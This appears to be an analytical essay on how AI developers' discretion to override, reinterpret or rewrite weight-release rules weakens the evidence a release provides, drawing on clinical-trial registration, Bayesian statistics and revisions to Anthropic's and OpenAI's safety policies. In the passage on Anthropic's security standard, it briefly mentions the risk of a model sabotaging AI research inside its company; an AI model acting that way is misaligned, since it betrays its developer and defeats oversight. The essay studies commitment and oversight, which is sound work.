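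Suppose a developer that follows its release rule publishes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. Publication is then nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 9). Someone who initially thought a model was 20% likely to be dangerous would lower that estimate to about 2.7% after seeing it published.

Now suppose the developer overrides 80% of halts, whether or not the model is dangerous. It then publishes 98% of safe models (90% that pass and 8% that fail) and 82% of dangerous ones (10% that pass and 72% that fail). The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, and the probability of danger after the release is about 17%. The tests are as accurate as before, but publication is now very weak evidence that a model passed them.

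If the developer overrides a share r of its halts, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

| Halts overridden | Likelihood ratio of proceeding | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 6.2 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 5% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 17% |

If a developer overrides a share r of halts, it publishes at least that share of dangerous models, so the likelihood ratio of proceeding can't exceed 1/r, whatever the test. Overriding one halt in ten nearly halves the ratio for a weaker test, and good tests lose the most. In the invented plan with 40 test break-ins, the ratio falls from about 92 if the developer always obeys the result to about 8 if it overrides a tenth of the halts.

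Outsiders usually have to guess r. Someone who thinks a developer is equally likely to follow its rule strictly or to override 80% of halts should use a ratio of about 2. That ratio applies even if the developer has a strict but private rule, so careful developers have a reason to commit to their rules publicly.

A long record without a halt is a warning sign that a developer may be overriding its halt criteria. If 20% of a developer's models are dangerous and it follows the rule strictly, it would halt about a quarter of its releases, and the chance of ten releases in a row without a halt would be 5%. If it overrode 80% of halts, the chance would be 59%. A developer that makes only safe models could also have such a record, but false alarms would reduce the chance to 35% if it followed the rule strictly.

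Economists study the same problem as persuasion. A prosecutor who mainly wants convictions can't credibly tell a judge much, since the judge expects the prosecutor to call the defendant guilty regardless of the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) explains that the prosecutor's statements can become informative if the prosecutor commits to an investigation and to disclosing whatever it finds. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) models partial commitment. A sender announces a reporting rule that determines the message with some probability, called the sender's credibility. Otherwise the sender sees the truth and chooses the message freely, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. A developer that overrides 80% of halts is like a sender with a credibility of 20% who says "proceed" whenever free to choose.

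### The routes discretion can take

A developer can also reach the answer it wants through smaller choices that are harder to see than an announced override, often without acting in bad faith. The table shows three such choices applied to the 40-task plan, in which the developer should publish only if the model completes 5 or fewer break-ins. As before, safe models complete 10% of tasks on average and dangerous ones 30%.

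| What the developer does | Safe models published | Dangerous models published | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 79% | 0.9% | 92 |
| Runs five separate sets of 40 tasks and counts the most reassuring | Almost 100% | 4% | 24 |
| Raises the limit to 8 when the score is 6, 7 or 8 | 98% | 11% | 9 |
| Keeps the limit at 5 but rejects up to three successes as invalid | 98% | 11% | 9 |

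Choosing which observations to count is hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific judgement, because there is usually a reasonable argument for counting each one. OpenAI read the GPT-2 credibility surveys in two ways, one favouring a halt and the other favouring release, and both readings were sensible.

Moving the threshold weakens the evidence more in this example, but outsiders can detect it if the developer published the original limit and the score. They can also ignore the new limit and judge the score themselves. A score of 8 is still evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.5.

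Reinterpreting a result that crossed a threshold has the same effect as raising the threshold, but is harder to notice. If the written limit is 5 and the laboratory revises a score of 8 to 5 before publishing it, only someone with the laboratory's records would know the original score.

A developer can also extend the observation window until the results look good. Suppose it will publish after a month without a confirmed report of serious misuse. A safe model leads to one such report every ten months on average, and a dangerous one leads to three a month. A single quiet month has a likelihood ratio of about 18 in favor of safety, because only 5% of dangerous models would produce one. If the developer restarts the clock after each bad month, for up to six months, 26% of dangerous models will eventually have a quiet month and the ratio falls to about 4. Repeated looks at the data in clinical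 trials cause a related problem. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) points out that stopping on extreme values biases the data towards them, and that Bayesian methods don't prevent this.

Selective reporting doesn't change the release decision, but it changes which evidence others see. A developer might commission reports from three laboratories and publish only the most favourable. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), a theoretical study of people who choose which facts to pass on, finds that even a small wish to persuade can greatly reduce how much the audience learns if the sender hasn't committed in advance to how they will choose. In the model of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender commits to a first experiment but can run more and reveal only some of the results. This freedom matters only if the receiver is unsure how many experiments the sender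 can run. A developer can reduce that uncertainty by listing, before the results arrive, every evaluation it commissions.

### What happened when researchers had to commit

Some evidence of how much these freedoms matter in practice comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have an incentive to report a positive result (one that supports the treatment or hypothesis), much as a developer has an incentive to proceed.

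*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Researchers had publicly registered their main outcome before publication in all of the trials published from 2000 onwards and in none of the earlier ones.

| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
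|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, they might have reported success in nearly half of the trials, close to the proportion before 2000.

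The design of Kaplan and Irvin's study can't show that registration caused the fall, and they did not claim that it did. Every trial after the dividing line was registered and none before it was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes a new treatment's added benefit harder to detect. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, because researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, and companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results.

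Registering a clinical trial doesn't remove its sponsor's influence. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* looked at registered trials with at least 300 participants. Among those with results, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 7 of 28 others. Companies may test more promising drugs, but they can also choose easier questions before they register. A developer that writes its own release rule can likewise choose a test it expects its model to pass.

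#### Outcome switching

Researchers don't always keep to what they register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each article with the trial's original protocol, or with its registry entry if no protocol was available. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

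Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of planned main outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and they included 365 new outcomes that were not labelled as new. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its judgement to decide which outcomes to report, and published none of the letters it received.

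Changes to a trial's outcomes tend to favour positive results, although a discrepancy alone doesn't prove bias, because researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite a 2009 audit that found altered main outcomes in 46 of 147 properly registered trials. The auditors could determine the direction of the change in 23 cases, and 19 of those favoured a statistically significant result. In a later audit of 180 trials, 54 of 82 such changes did. Prieto and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed audits that found no such pattern, but it would take many of those to outweigh these two.

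Researchers can switch outcomes in ways that closely resemble a developer's options between stages. They promote a secondary outcome to the main one, redefine what counts as a response to treatment, measure at a different time, or leave an outcome out. Redefinition alone can change a result greatly. When researchers reanalysed one trial using eight definitions of bleeding, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large apparent effect, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Nobody showed that the original team had picked a convenient definition, but the choice could have determined the trial's conclusion.

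#### Registered reports

Psychologists have gone further than registration with the registered report, in which a journal reviews the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before the study begins and commits to publishing the article whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether their conclusions fit the evidence, but they may not object to the methods already approved.

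In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is suspiciously high because, as Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology*, psychology studies are notoriously weak at detecting real effects.

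Some of the gap probably has other causes. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, suggest that researchers may use the format for riskier hypotheses because they know the journal will publish the results even if the hypothesis fails. The format may also attract people who are unusually careful in all their work.

*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) found a smaller gap after matching 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields to ordinary articles from the same journals and period, on topics as similar as possible. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary article. That gap is still large, but matching articles can't remove differences between the people who wrote them.

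Posting a plan alone seems to achieve less. O'Mahony notes that nobody typically holds researchers to an ordinary preregistration, that they often deviate from it, and that many plans are too vague to check. In one study, readers' agreement on how many hypotheses a preregistration contained was as low as 14%. An outsider would have similar trouble checking whether a developer has completed its "security assessments".

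These studies give good reason to think that people get more of the results they want when they can make choices after seeing the results, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many more. They also suggest that a written plan needs someone with the power to enforce it, though the medical journals had the power to insist on the registered outcomes and often didn't use it.

### The objection from the likelihood principle

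Many Bayesian statisticians would say that a developer's plans are irrelevant to what its data show. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data, not on what the researcher would have done had the data been different. In a passage from the early 1960s that *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes, Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued that data collected until they met some criterion mean exactly what they would have meant if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start.

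Suppose that in the break-in test, one laboratory plans 40 tasks and the model completes 5, while another laboratory keeps testing until the fifth success, which comes on task 40. The first result can occur in 658,008 orders and the second in only 82,251, because its last task must be a success. But the number of orders multiplies the probability of the result for safe and dangerous models alike, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio, which is 27 in both cases.

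A simulation by Rouder, described in de Heide and Grünwald's *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), supports the argument. Rouder generated 40,000 sets of data, half from each of two hypotheses, and stopped adding to each set when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds remained accurate. When they favoured a hypothesis by 3.5 to 1, for example, that hypothesis had produced such data about 3.5 times as often as the other. Gelman, in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2014), also considers it legitimate to keep adding data until a result appears, though he thinks this makes the analysis somewhat less robust.

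The objection is correct when the reader has all the data, starts from a prior they actually believe, and has a sound model of how the data arose. These conditions often don't hold when a developer's evidence is private.

#### When some of the data are missing

The developer in the earlier example runs up to five versions of a test and publishes at the first pass. In each version, 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass. Suppose a model fails the first four versions and passes the fifth.

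| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All five results | About 1/800 | 99.5% |
| Only that the model passed, believing there was one test | 3 | 8% |
| Only that the model passed, knowing that the developer would try five times | 1.2 | 17% |

A reader who sees all five results doesn't need to know the developer's plan, as the likelihood principle implies. The four failures are overwhelming evidence of danger. If the developer reports only the pass, the reader observes only that announcement, and its probability depends on what the developer would have done after a failure. A Bayesian therefore has to consider the plan, because the likelihood principle applies to the announcement, not to the test result alone.

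The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. If the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time, even though the contestant sees the same thing. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that the usual wrong answer comes from ignoring the protocol that produced the observation. They add that the relevant probabilities are not always clear even to someone who takes the protocol into account, and an outsider guessing at a developer's unwritten rule faces the same difficulty.

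Outsiders can sometimes get full information without a binding commitment from the developer. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can hide unfavourable experiments may still reach the same outcome in equilibrium as one who has committed to full disclosure. This requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment, and that the receiver has a "punishing" response that the sender never prefers to the outcomes it would get by persuading. A regulator that refused permission whenever the evidence looked incomplete would have such a response. A public that learns of a release only when the weights become available has much less to threaten the developer with, because customers can refuse to use the model but attackers will download it anyway.

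#### When people disagree about the prior or the model

Even with complete data, readers can reach different conclusions. Five break-ins in 40 tasks give a likelihood ratio of 27 if dangerous models complete 30% of the tasks, but only about 1.9 if they complete 20%. A developer could therefore report everything, reason correctly from its own assumptions, and still leave a reasonable critic unconvinced.

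Statisticians do not always believe the priors they use, either. Many choose a standard one for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald tested this with a bet on a coin's bias that anyone who believed one popular prior should accept. It would pay 11 cents if the coin almost always landed the same way up, and cost 100 cents if it was almost exactly fair. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused. When the two researchers fixed the true effect at particular values, instead of drawing it from the prior as Rouder had, the odds were no longer accurate if the decision to stop had depended on the data. They concluded that using the results to decide when to stop makes conclusions more sensitive to the choice of prior.

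Choosing what to report after seeing the results has a similar effect. The statistician Dawid observed that a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion about a quantity whether the researcher chose that quantity beforehand or because it stood out in the data. Senn, in *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's*, reworked the problem with a more detailed model and found that the answer depended disturbingly on the prior. When a developer highlights its most reassuring result, how much to discount that result depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the result alone.

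The model of the data can also be wrong. Gelman warns that a reader can ignore the stopping rule only if the analysis allows for changes over time. Reports of misuse might fall in August because the security staff who file them are on holiday. A developer that closes its window when reports fall would be likely to close it in August, and an analysis that assumed a constant rate would make the release look safer than it was. A closing date fixed in March might also be in August, but not because of the lull.

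### The case for keeping some discretion

No rule can anticipate every situation. A model might break out of its test environment, or a fault in the scoring software might trigger a halt by mistake. A threshold may also turn out to be unreasonable, as requiring 99.9% accuracy in detecting GPT-2's text probably would have been. A developer that followed its rule even in these cases would be predictable, but the rule would lead it to make some bad decisions.

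Trial boards such as CAST's treat stopping boundaries as guidelines for similar reasons. In the James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, the interviewer and the statistician agree that deciding when to stop is a quandary, even with decades of statistical methods available. But trial boards usually have no stake in the treatment, and a regulator can later examine their reasons. A developer that overrides its own rule does have a stake in the decision and may never face such a review.

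The strongest case for discretion is that a developer may know more than it can write into a rule. If its private judgement is excellent, it will make better decisions by departing from the rule when the two conflict. But outsiders can't see how good that judgement is, so better decisions may come with weaker public evidence.

The developer's judgement about which halts to override would have to be very good to avoid weakening the evidence. Under the rule that publishes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio of proceeding is 9. Overriding every false alarm and no correct halt would raise it only to 10. To keep it from falling below 9, the developer must be at least 81 times as likely to override a false alarm as a correct halt. Perfect overrides would add little to the evidence, but they would still be valuable because they would release the 10% of safe models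 that the rule wrongly stops.

If a single model was 20% likely to be dangerous before the test, a result that triggers a halt raises the probability to 69%. A developer that releases weights only when that probability is below 1% would then need new evidence that is more than 200 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A statement that the developer investigated and is comfortable is unlikely to be evidence that strong.

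Developers can get much of the flexibility they need without an override. If the scoring software was faulty, the adjudicator can void the result and order a retest, provided the rule allows this and the same fault would also have voided a pass. If the threshold was a mistake, the developer can change it for the next model. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change, and they openly added two unplanned outcomes to their own study. Readers can take a declared change into account when they judge the result, but once the weights are published, they can't reverse the decision if they find the reasons poor.

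### Freedom to halt and freedom to proceed

Discretion has very different effects depending on whether it can move the decision toward halting or toward proceeding. The table starts from the same rule and adds one freedom at a time.

| Freedom the developer uses | Safe models published | Dangerous models published | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
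| None | 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.7% |
| Stops 20% of permitted releases at random | 72% | 8% | 9 | 2.7% |
| Stops 10% of permitted releases of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones | 81% | 5% | 16 | 1.5% |
| Overrides 20% of halts at random | 92% | 28% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Overrides 20% of false alarms and 5% of correct halts | 92% | 14.5% | 6.3 | 3.8% |

Stopping permitted releases at random is wasteful but leaves the ratio unchanged, because it removes the same fraction of safe and dangerous models. The ratio improves if the developer can spot any danger that the test missed, and gets worse only if the developer's extra halts stop a larger fraction of safe models than of dangerous ones. Overriding halts at random is much worse, because most dangerous models are among those halted. Even a developer that overrides false alarms four times as often as correct halts weakens the evidence.

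A halt is weaker evidence of danger if the developer can also stop releases that the criteria permit. Under the strict rule, a halt raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 69%, but if the developer also stops a fifth of permitted releases at random, a halt raises it only to 45%. A company could withhold a valuable model for commercial reasons and present the decision as caution. Researchers and smaller companies would then lose access to the weights, and the public might believe the model was more dangerous than it was. The company could correct both problems later by releasing the weights.

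A developer could also abuse the freedom to hold a release. If it can pause without a trigger, run another test and count only the new result, it can again keep testing until the model passes. The rule should therefore require a developer that begins a discretionary hold to state at the start what further evidence it will collect, and to judge that evidence together with all the evidence it already had.

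## Changing the rule, and leaks and rival releases that overtake it

A developer can avoid overriding its release rule by rewriting it. If it raises the limit after a model has failed, the release complies with the new rule, but outsiders should treat the release no more favorably than one that openly broke the old rule.

The developer may have been sincere when it wrote the rule. Suppose its promise to halt if a model fails a test attracts partners and customers worth $50 million, and halting would lose it $100 million in business. If the developer puts the chance of failure at one in five, the promise has an expected cost of $20 million and is worth making. Once the model has failed, the developer already has most of what the promise could bring. Breaking its word might then cost it $30 million in lost trust, which is cheaper than losing $100 million by halting.

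Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan can be best in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. For example, a government that offers patents to encourage inventions could gain by cancelling them once the inventions exist. Inventors who foresee this will invent less.

In the same way, a developer whose partners expect it to back out will get less for its promise, so it can benefit from being bound to keep it. In the example, halting becomes the cheaper choice once the cost of breaking the promise rises by more than $70 million.

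### Safety policies revised near the deadline

The best-documented revisions are to company-wide safety policies, which mostly concern hosted models. A company that loosens such a policy can later tighten it and apply stricter safeguards to the same model, but a developer that loosens a release rule and publishes the weights cannot undo the release.

#### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for these safeguards, but its Responsible Scaling Policy also required them for any model it couldn't show was sufficiently far below that threshold.

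Eight days before the launch, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Under the old text, the only insiders the security did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the exclusion. The weapons threat that ASL-3 covers involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they would be more likely to get one by tricking the safeguards than through an employee's theft. In AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which doesn't require theft. Critics replied that stolen weights could spread widely, that attackers often break in through an insider's account, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees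 the exclusion covered. They also asked whether Anthropic would have met the old standard on launch day, which can't be determined from the published documents.

Even people at the company had disagreed about what the standard required, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some thought it meant protecting the weights from technical employees with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. The change may therefore have been partly a clarification. But Anthropic chose the reading that was easier to meet eight days before it had to comply, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fitted its security to the standard or the standard to its security.

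#### Version 3 of the policy, February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following these recommendations alone.

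Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them, which gave it a weak case for asking others to act. It also cited political hostility to regulation and safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Under the old promise, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the pressure. Karnofsky also thinks that waiting until the last possible moment to change the policy would have sent a worse signal to other developers,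 and that moment could have come fairly soon.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that few critics had given specifics about who had promised what.

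The old promise had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to the original 2023 policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers understandably missed the exception because it was in a footnote, so a release rule should put its exceptions next to the promise they qualify. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

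Anthropic also kept changing its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table draws on Anthropic's list of updates (2026), the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and a securities filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out |
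| 24 February | Replaced the threshold with a higher one: a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 2 April | Specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity |
| 8 July | Specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI |
| 10 November | Announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models |

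The July change made the threshold harder to cross, a month before Anthropic reported being just below it. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic AI self-improvement and has been difficult to define, which is plausible. It also declared in November that it had met the threshold, although its newest released model had not. At the end of that month, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

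Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against the cynical view that it changes its policy only to keep releasing models. But it paused by choice, and outsiders could not have predicted from its policy when it would pause or what would make it resume.

#### OpenAI's rival-release clause, April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy models rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The April 2025 exception for rival releases, described earlier, requires OpenAI to announce any change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI said it must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

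Writing an exception in advance, with a duty to announce its use, is better than inventing one when deciding whether to release. The main weakness is that OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. The clause also fits published weights badly, because users can strip the safeguards from either company's public model, so OpenAI's safeguards could hardly be more protective than the rival's. Read strictly, the clause would never let OpenAI publish weights that its framework otherwise required it to withhold.

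### How clinical trials change their rules

Researchers often have good reasons to change a trial's plan, and can do so without losing credibility. ACTT-1, a US trial of the drug remdesivir for COVID-19, originally planned to compare patients' condition on day 15. In March 2020, as doctors learned that the illness often lasted longer than expected, the trial's statisticians, who did not know which patients had received the drug, proposed measuring time to recovery instead. The researchers finalised the change on 2 April, before any interim results were available.

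The researchers published their reason for the change and analysed both the original measure and the new one. Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on placebo. The original measure also favoured the drug, so readers who distrusted the change could see that it had not created the result.

A developer can adopt similar provisions for a weight release.

| In a trial | In a weight release |
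|---|---|
| Researchers date the plan and every amendment | The developer publishes the rule, with a date that others can verify, before the stage begins |
| They make changes before seeing interim results | A looser limit applies only if the developer adopted it before anyone tested the model; otherwise it waits for the next model |
| They publish their reasons | A public log gives the old wording, the new wording, the reason, who approved the change and which results they had seen |
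| They report the analysis under both plans | The developer reports the decision under both rules and follows the stricter one |

If some details of a test have to stay secret, the developer can publish a hash of the confidential document at the start and later show the document to an auditor, who can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.

Changing a rule without knowing the results is harder in AI than in medicine. ACTT-1's statisticians could easily avoid knowing which patients had received the drug, but a developer has usually been trying out its own model for weeks before an outside laboratory begins. Even if the developer changes the rule before the laboratory reports, it may already have a good idea of what the laboratory will find. A developer should therefore set the limits before its own first dangerous-capability test, or at least disclose the internal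 scores it had when it changed the limits.

Anthropic already keeps part of such a log. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each completed goal. One goal, set in February 2026, was for Anthropic to match its bug-bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards by January 2027. The page records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

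Summaries of changes can omit the most important ones. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On its web page, the company announced the replacement commitment without mentioning the old one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company over this, but later added that a linked document comparing the two versions did discuss the change. A log should list every promise the developer removes, where readers will see it.

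If the developer must follow the stricter of the old and new rules, it gains nothing by loosening the rule late. In the invented 40-task plan, this requirement would keep the likelihood ratio of publication at 92 even if the developer raised its limit after seeing the score. When the developer and the adjudicator disagree about which version applies, the default should be to hold the release.

For a company-wide policy that has no single test date, a notice period could serve a similar purpose. Anthropic's policy requires the company only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. With 90 days' notice, the security change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, long after the launch of Claude Opus 4.

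Karnofsky would object that binding commitments are hard to get right, and that a bad one can divert people from more useful safety work. This objection is serious for a policy that sets safeguards for models several years away, but much weaker for a release rule, which covers one model for a few weeks or months. The developer knows roughly what the model can do when it writes the rule, and it can correct any mistake when it writes the next one.

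### When the weights leak

Even if a developer follows its release rule, the weights can leak before the rule allows their release. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. If a plan called for 60 days of observation, a leak that early would come with 48 days remaining.

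During hosted access, the weights can leak only through theft or through someone who has a copy. The risk grows with the number of copies. If each outside organisation with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it during this period, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 5 organisations, 18% with 20 and 39% with 50. This is another reason to have testers work on the developer's own computers.

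A leak weakens the case for withholding the weights but does not remove it. Determined attackers will look for leaked files, while most companies will avoid them. Suppose the leak has already caused 80% of the harm that official publication would cause if the model is dangerous, and brought 20% of the benefit if it is safe. If the original harm H was 99 times the benefit B, publishing officially now adds 19.8B in harm or 0.8B in benefit. The acceptable probability of danger rises from 1% to

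0.8 / (0.8 + 19.8) ≈ 3.9%

In the break-in plan, this raises the limit from 5 to 6, and a model that completed 7 would remain unpublished. The 80% and 20% are guesses, but the threshold would approach 100% only if a leak accounted for nearly all the harm.

A rule that treated every leak as permission to publish would also reward poor security, and it would let a single employee who favoured openness force a release. A leak should instead trigger a hold. The adjudicator checks whether the leaked files match the current weights or come from an earlier version. The developer warns likely targets, and the laboratory finishes its tests, because defenders now need to know what the model can do. The adjudicator then decides, by a date fixed in the rule, whether and how much to change the limit.

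### When a rival publishes first

A rival may publish a similar model during the window, as other organisations did before the last stage of GPT-2. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a halt may protect very little. But "others have released it" is an easy thing to say, and a developer under pressure will be tempted to see equivalence everywhere. A release rule could accept the argument only if all of these conditions hold:

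- Anyone can already download the rival's weights. An announcement, a hosted service or a rumour does not count.
- The adjudicator has tested both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same budget for fine-tuning.
- The rival's model does at least as well on every test that led to the halt, and does so again on new tasks.
- The developer's model is below the rule's absolute ceiling, which prevents a series of small steps from adding up.
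- The developer announces that it is relying on the exception before it publishes.

The repeat test guards against picking a lucky score. Suppose the developer's model completes 9 of 40 break-ins, and ten available open models each complete 15% of such tasks on average. Each open model has about a 14% chance of scoring 9 or more. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 77%, so a developer that tests all ten will probably find a false match. If the adjudicator then tests the best scorer on 40 new tasks and again requires at least 9, the chance of a false match falls to about 10%.

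These checks might take several weeks. If the two models are equivalent, society loses little by waiting, because the public already has most of the benefit through the rival's model. The developer might still lose users to the rival in the meantime, which is a real commercial cost.

The exception should also need approval from someone senior to the people who normally decide. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy similarly requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report, instead of just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that others already pose. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. A developer that publishes dangerous weights because a rival already has should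 likewise have to say that the weights are dangerous.

### What could make the commitment hold

#### Publication and contracts

A published rule has some effect even if nobody can enforce it. Karnofsky thinks the old policy had influence mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly adopted a goal, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. But it could add those filters while still selling its models, and the embarrassment of breaking a public promise may not be enough to make it give up a release.

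Some observers concluded from version 3 that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless, according to thezvi. If customers come to agree, breaking a promise will do less harm to a developer's reputation, and developers will have less reason to keep their promises.

Contracts can add a financial cost to breaking the rule. A developer could deposit money with a third party, which would hand it to a fund for software maintainers if the developer published against the rule. In the opening example, the deposit would have to exceed $70 million. US courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the damage, so the parties would need to draft the agreement carefully. A small developer might also be unable to raise the money.

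#### State transparency laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

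A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. It would not change the decision in the opening example, although the publicity from a state lawsuit might cost the company more than the fine.

The laws also hold a developer only to what it has chosen to write, and a vague promise of "appropriate safeguards" is easy to keep. California lets a developer change its framework and take up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could apparently loosen a limit, publish the weights and explain the change a few weeks later. That might be tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can still restrict or withdraw, but published weights can't be recalled.

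Even a precise promise may lack legal force if it is in the wrong document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. A developer that wants legal backing for its release rule can get it by copying the rule and its amendment provisions into its statutory framework.

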